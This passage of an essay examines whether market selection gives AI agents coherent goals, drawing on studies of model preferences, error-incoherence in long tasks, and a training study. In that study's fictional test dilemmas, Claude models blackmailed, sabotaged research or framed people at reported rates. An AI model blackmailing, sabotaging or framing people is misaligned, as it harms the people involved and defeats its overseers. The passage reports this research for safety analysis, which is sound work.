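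The content of the preferences is more informative for a theory of market selection. Models choosing between a shorter and a longer version of the same task were more likely to take the shorter one if the work was dull, such as alphabetizing words, than if it was creative. More capable models showed this tendency more strongly. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. The measured effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Companies buy AI largely to do dull work, and many need it to deliver bad news, so neither preference is likely to have spread because it is profitable. Both may be correlated traits, side effects of something else that developers selected.

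Consistent preferences may also have little effect on a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models and used the fitted utilities to correctly predict 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked high or low, such as saving 1,000 people from a fatal illness. Other language models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

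| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Reward the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful result if it wins, against no stated result | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they had room to do better. They also didn't ignore consequences, since a harmful one made their work worse. They may have doubted that the sponsor would pay, but that doesn't easily explain the effect of the harmful consequence. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they accept that preferences could drive behavior in other settings. Still, a model can rank outcomes very consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

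Consistency can also disappear when the questions involve amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce the numbers that models give when they estimate a person's preferences, and finds that the judgments are inconsistent. A purchasing agent has to make judgments like these for its client, and a broker's profit depends on amounts rather than rankings.

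### Errors in long tasks

Choosing between two short options is also much easier than staying on course through a long job. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct refund is $50. One agent always pays $60, while another pays $40 half the time and $60 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias, as expected from an agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal, while the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the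 second.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family were tested on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of these settings, variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy.

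Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The training contained only one objective, so competing aims cannot explain the variance.

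*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by how long models reason about them, is not enough to support the conclusion. One problem is that hard questions take longer. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. But longer reasoning may not cause the incoherence, since a model may write more because it has already become incoherent.

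*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of incoherence differs greatly from the everyday one. The objection is fair, because the measure is the proportion of error that comes from variance. Suppose a larger model cuts its squared bias from 50 to 5 and its variance from 50 to 20. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although its answers vary much less. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. An agent with a stable but unwanted aim could also look incoherent if it pursued that aim in a different way each time.

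The results still weaken the inference from profit to coherent goals, because they suggest that an agent can do well on average without reliably following one plan. They also suggest how a company can look coherent when its agents don't. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If an agent's error is half squared bias and half variance, averaging 32 attempts reduces variance's share from 50% to 3%. A company that averaged refund decisions this way would appear to customers to have a consistent, slightly mistaken policy. If it then let one agent decide alone, its decisions would become less consistent again. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical when an agent's actions can't be undone. Companies may then have to rely on spending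 limits and human reviewers, which can also make a company's behavior steadier than any of its agents' behavior.

### Two ways to pass the same test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of different dispositions producing good test results. They tested Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of material.

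| Extra training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The test can't distinguish between the last two models, but a broader automated audit could, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on held-out audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

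A buyer who relied on the test would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, a detail that shouldn't matter to an agent with a stable goal.

The experiment offers some support for the argument that general principles are a compact way to perform well. Three million tokens of advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of similar cases, and the advice carried over better to other situations. If developers look for the way to pass that needs the least training data, they may sometimes choose the training that generalizes. But the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehavior on the test was 19%.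 They caution that their audits cover a limited set of failures, so even a score of zero doesn't guarantee safety.

### When a good record is better evidence of a goal

Varied tasks reveal most about an agent's goals when agents with different goals would perform differently on them. Suppose 20% of the purchasing agents on sale aim for the lowest total cost and the rest pick the lowest list price. If no order has hidden charges, both kinds succeed, so even a thousand successful orders leave the chance that an agent cares about total cost at 20%. If one order in ten has a hidden charge that makes the second kind fail, twenty successful orders raise the chance to 67%. The silent calculators in the token market, by contrast, had succeeded at only one kind of task under one payment rule.

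Longer jobs are a better test of whether an agent can stay on course, but they produce fewer results. An agent that makes each decision correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 decisions without an error 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time does so 90% of the time. Regular success in long jobs is therefore evidence that an agent can stay on course, or at least catch its own mistakes. But a job that takes three months gives a buyer only four results a year, which can easily be due to luck. The buyer also needs to know whether the agent stayed on course by itself or a manager regularly corrected it.

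High stakes strengthen the inference if failures are visible and buyers respond to them. The Texas generators are a reason not to assume this, since the money at stake explained little of the difference in how well they bid. High stakes also make buyers cautious. A company may limit its agent to spending $500 and require approval for anything unusual. The agent may then have a perfect record for years without ever having had a chance to misuse $50,000.

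Exploiters are useful because they look for inconsistencies that ordinary customers would never find. If a refund agent refuses a refund but agrees to "reverse the charge", fraudsters will soon learn which words to use. An agent that has survived many inventive fraudsters probably treats equivalent requests alike, unless its vendor has blocked the known tricks one by one. But this consistency doesn't show that the agent has a goal the buyer would approve of, since an agent that overcharges every customer by the same amount also gives fraudsters nothing to exploit.
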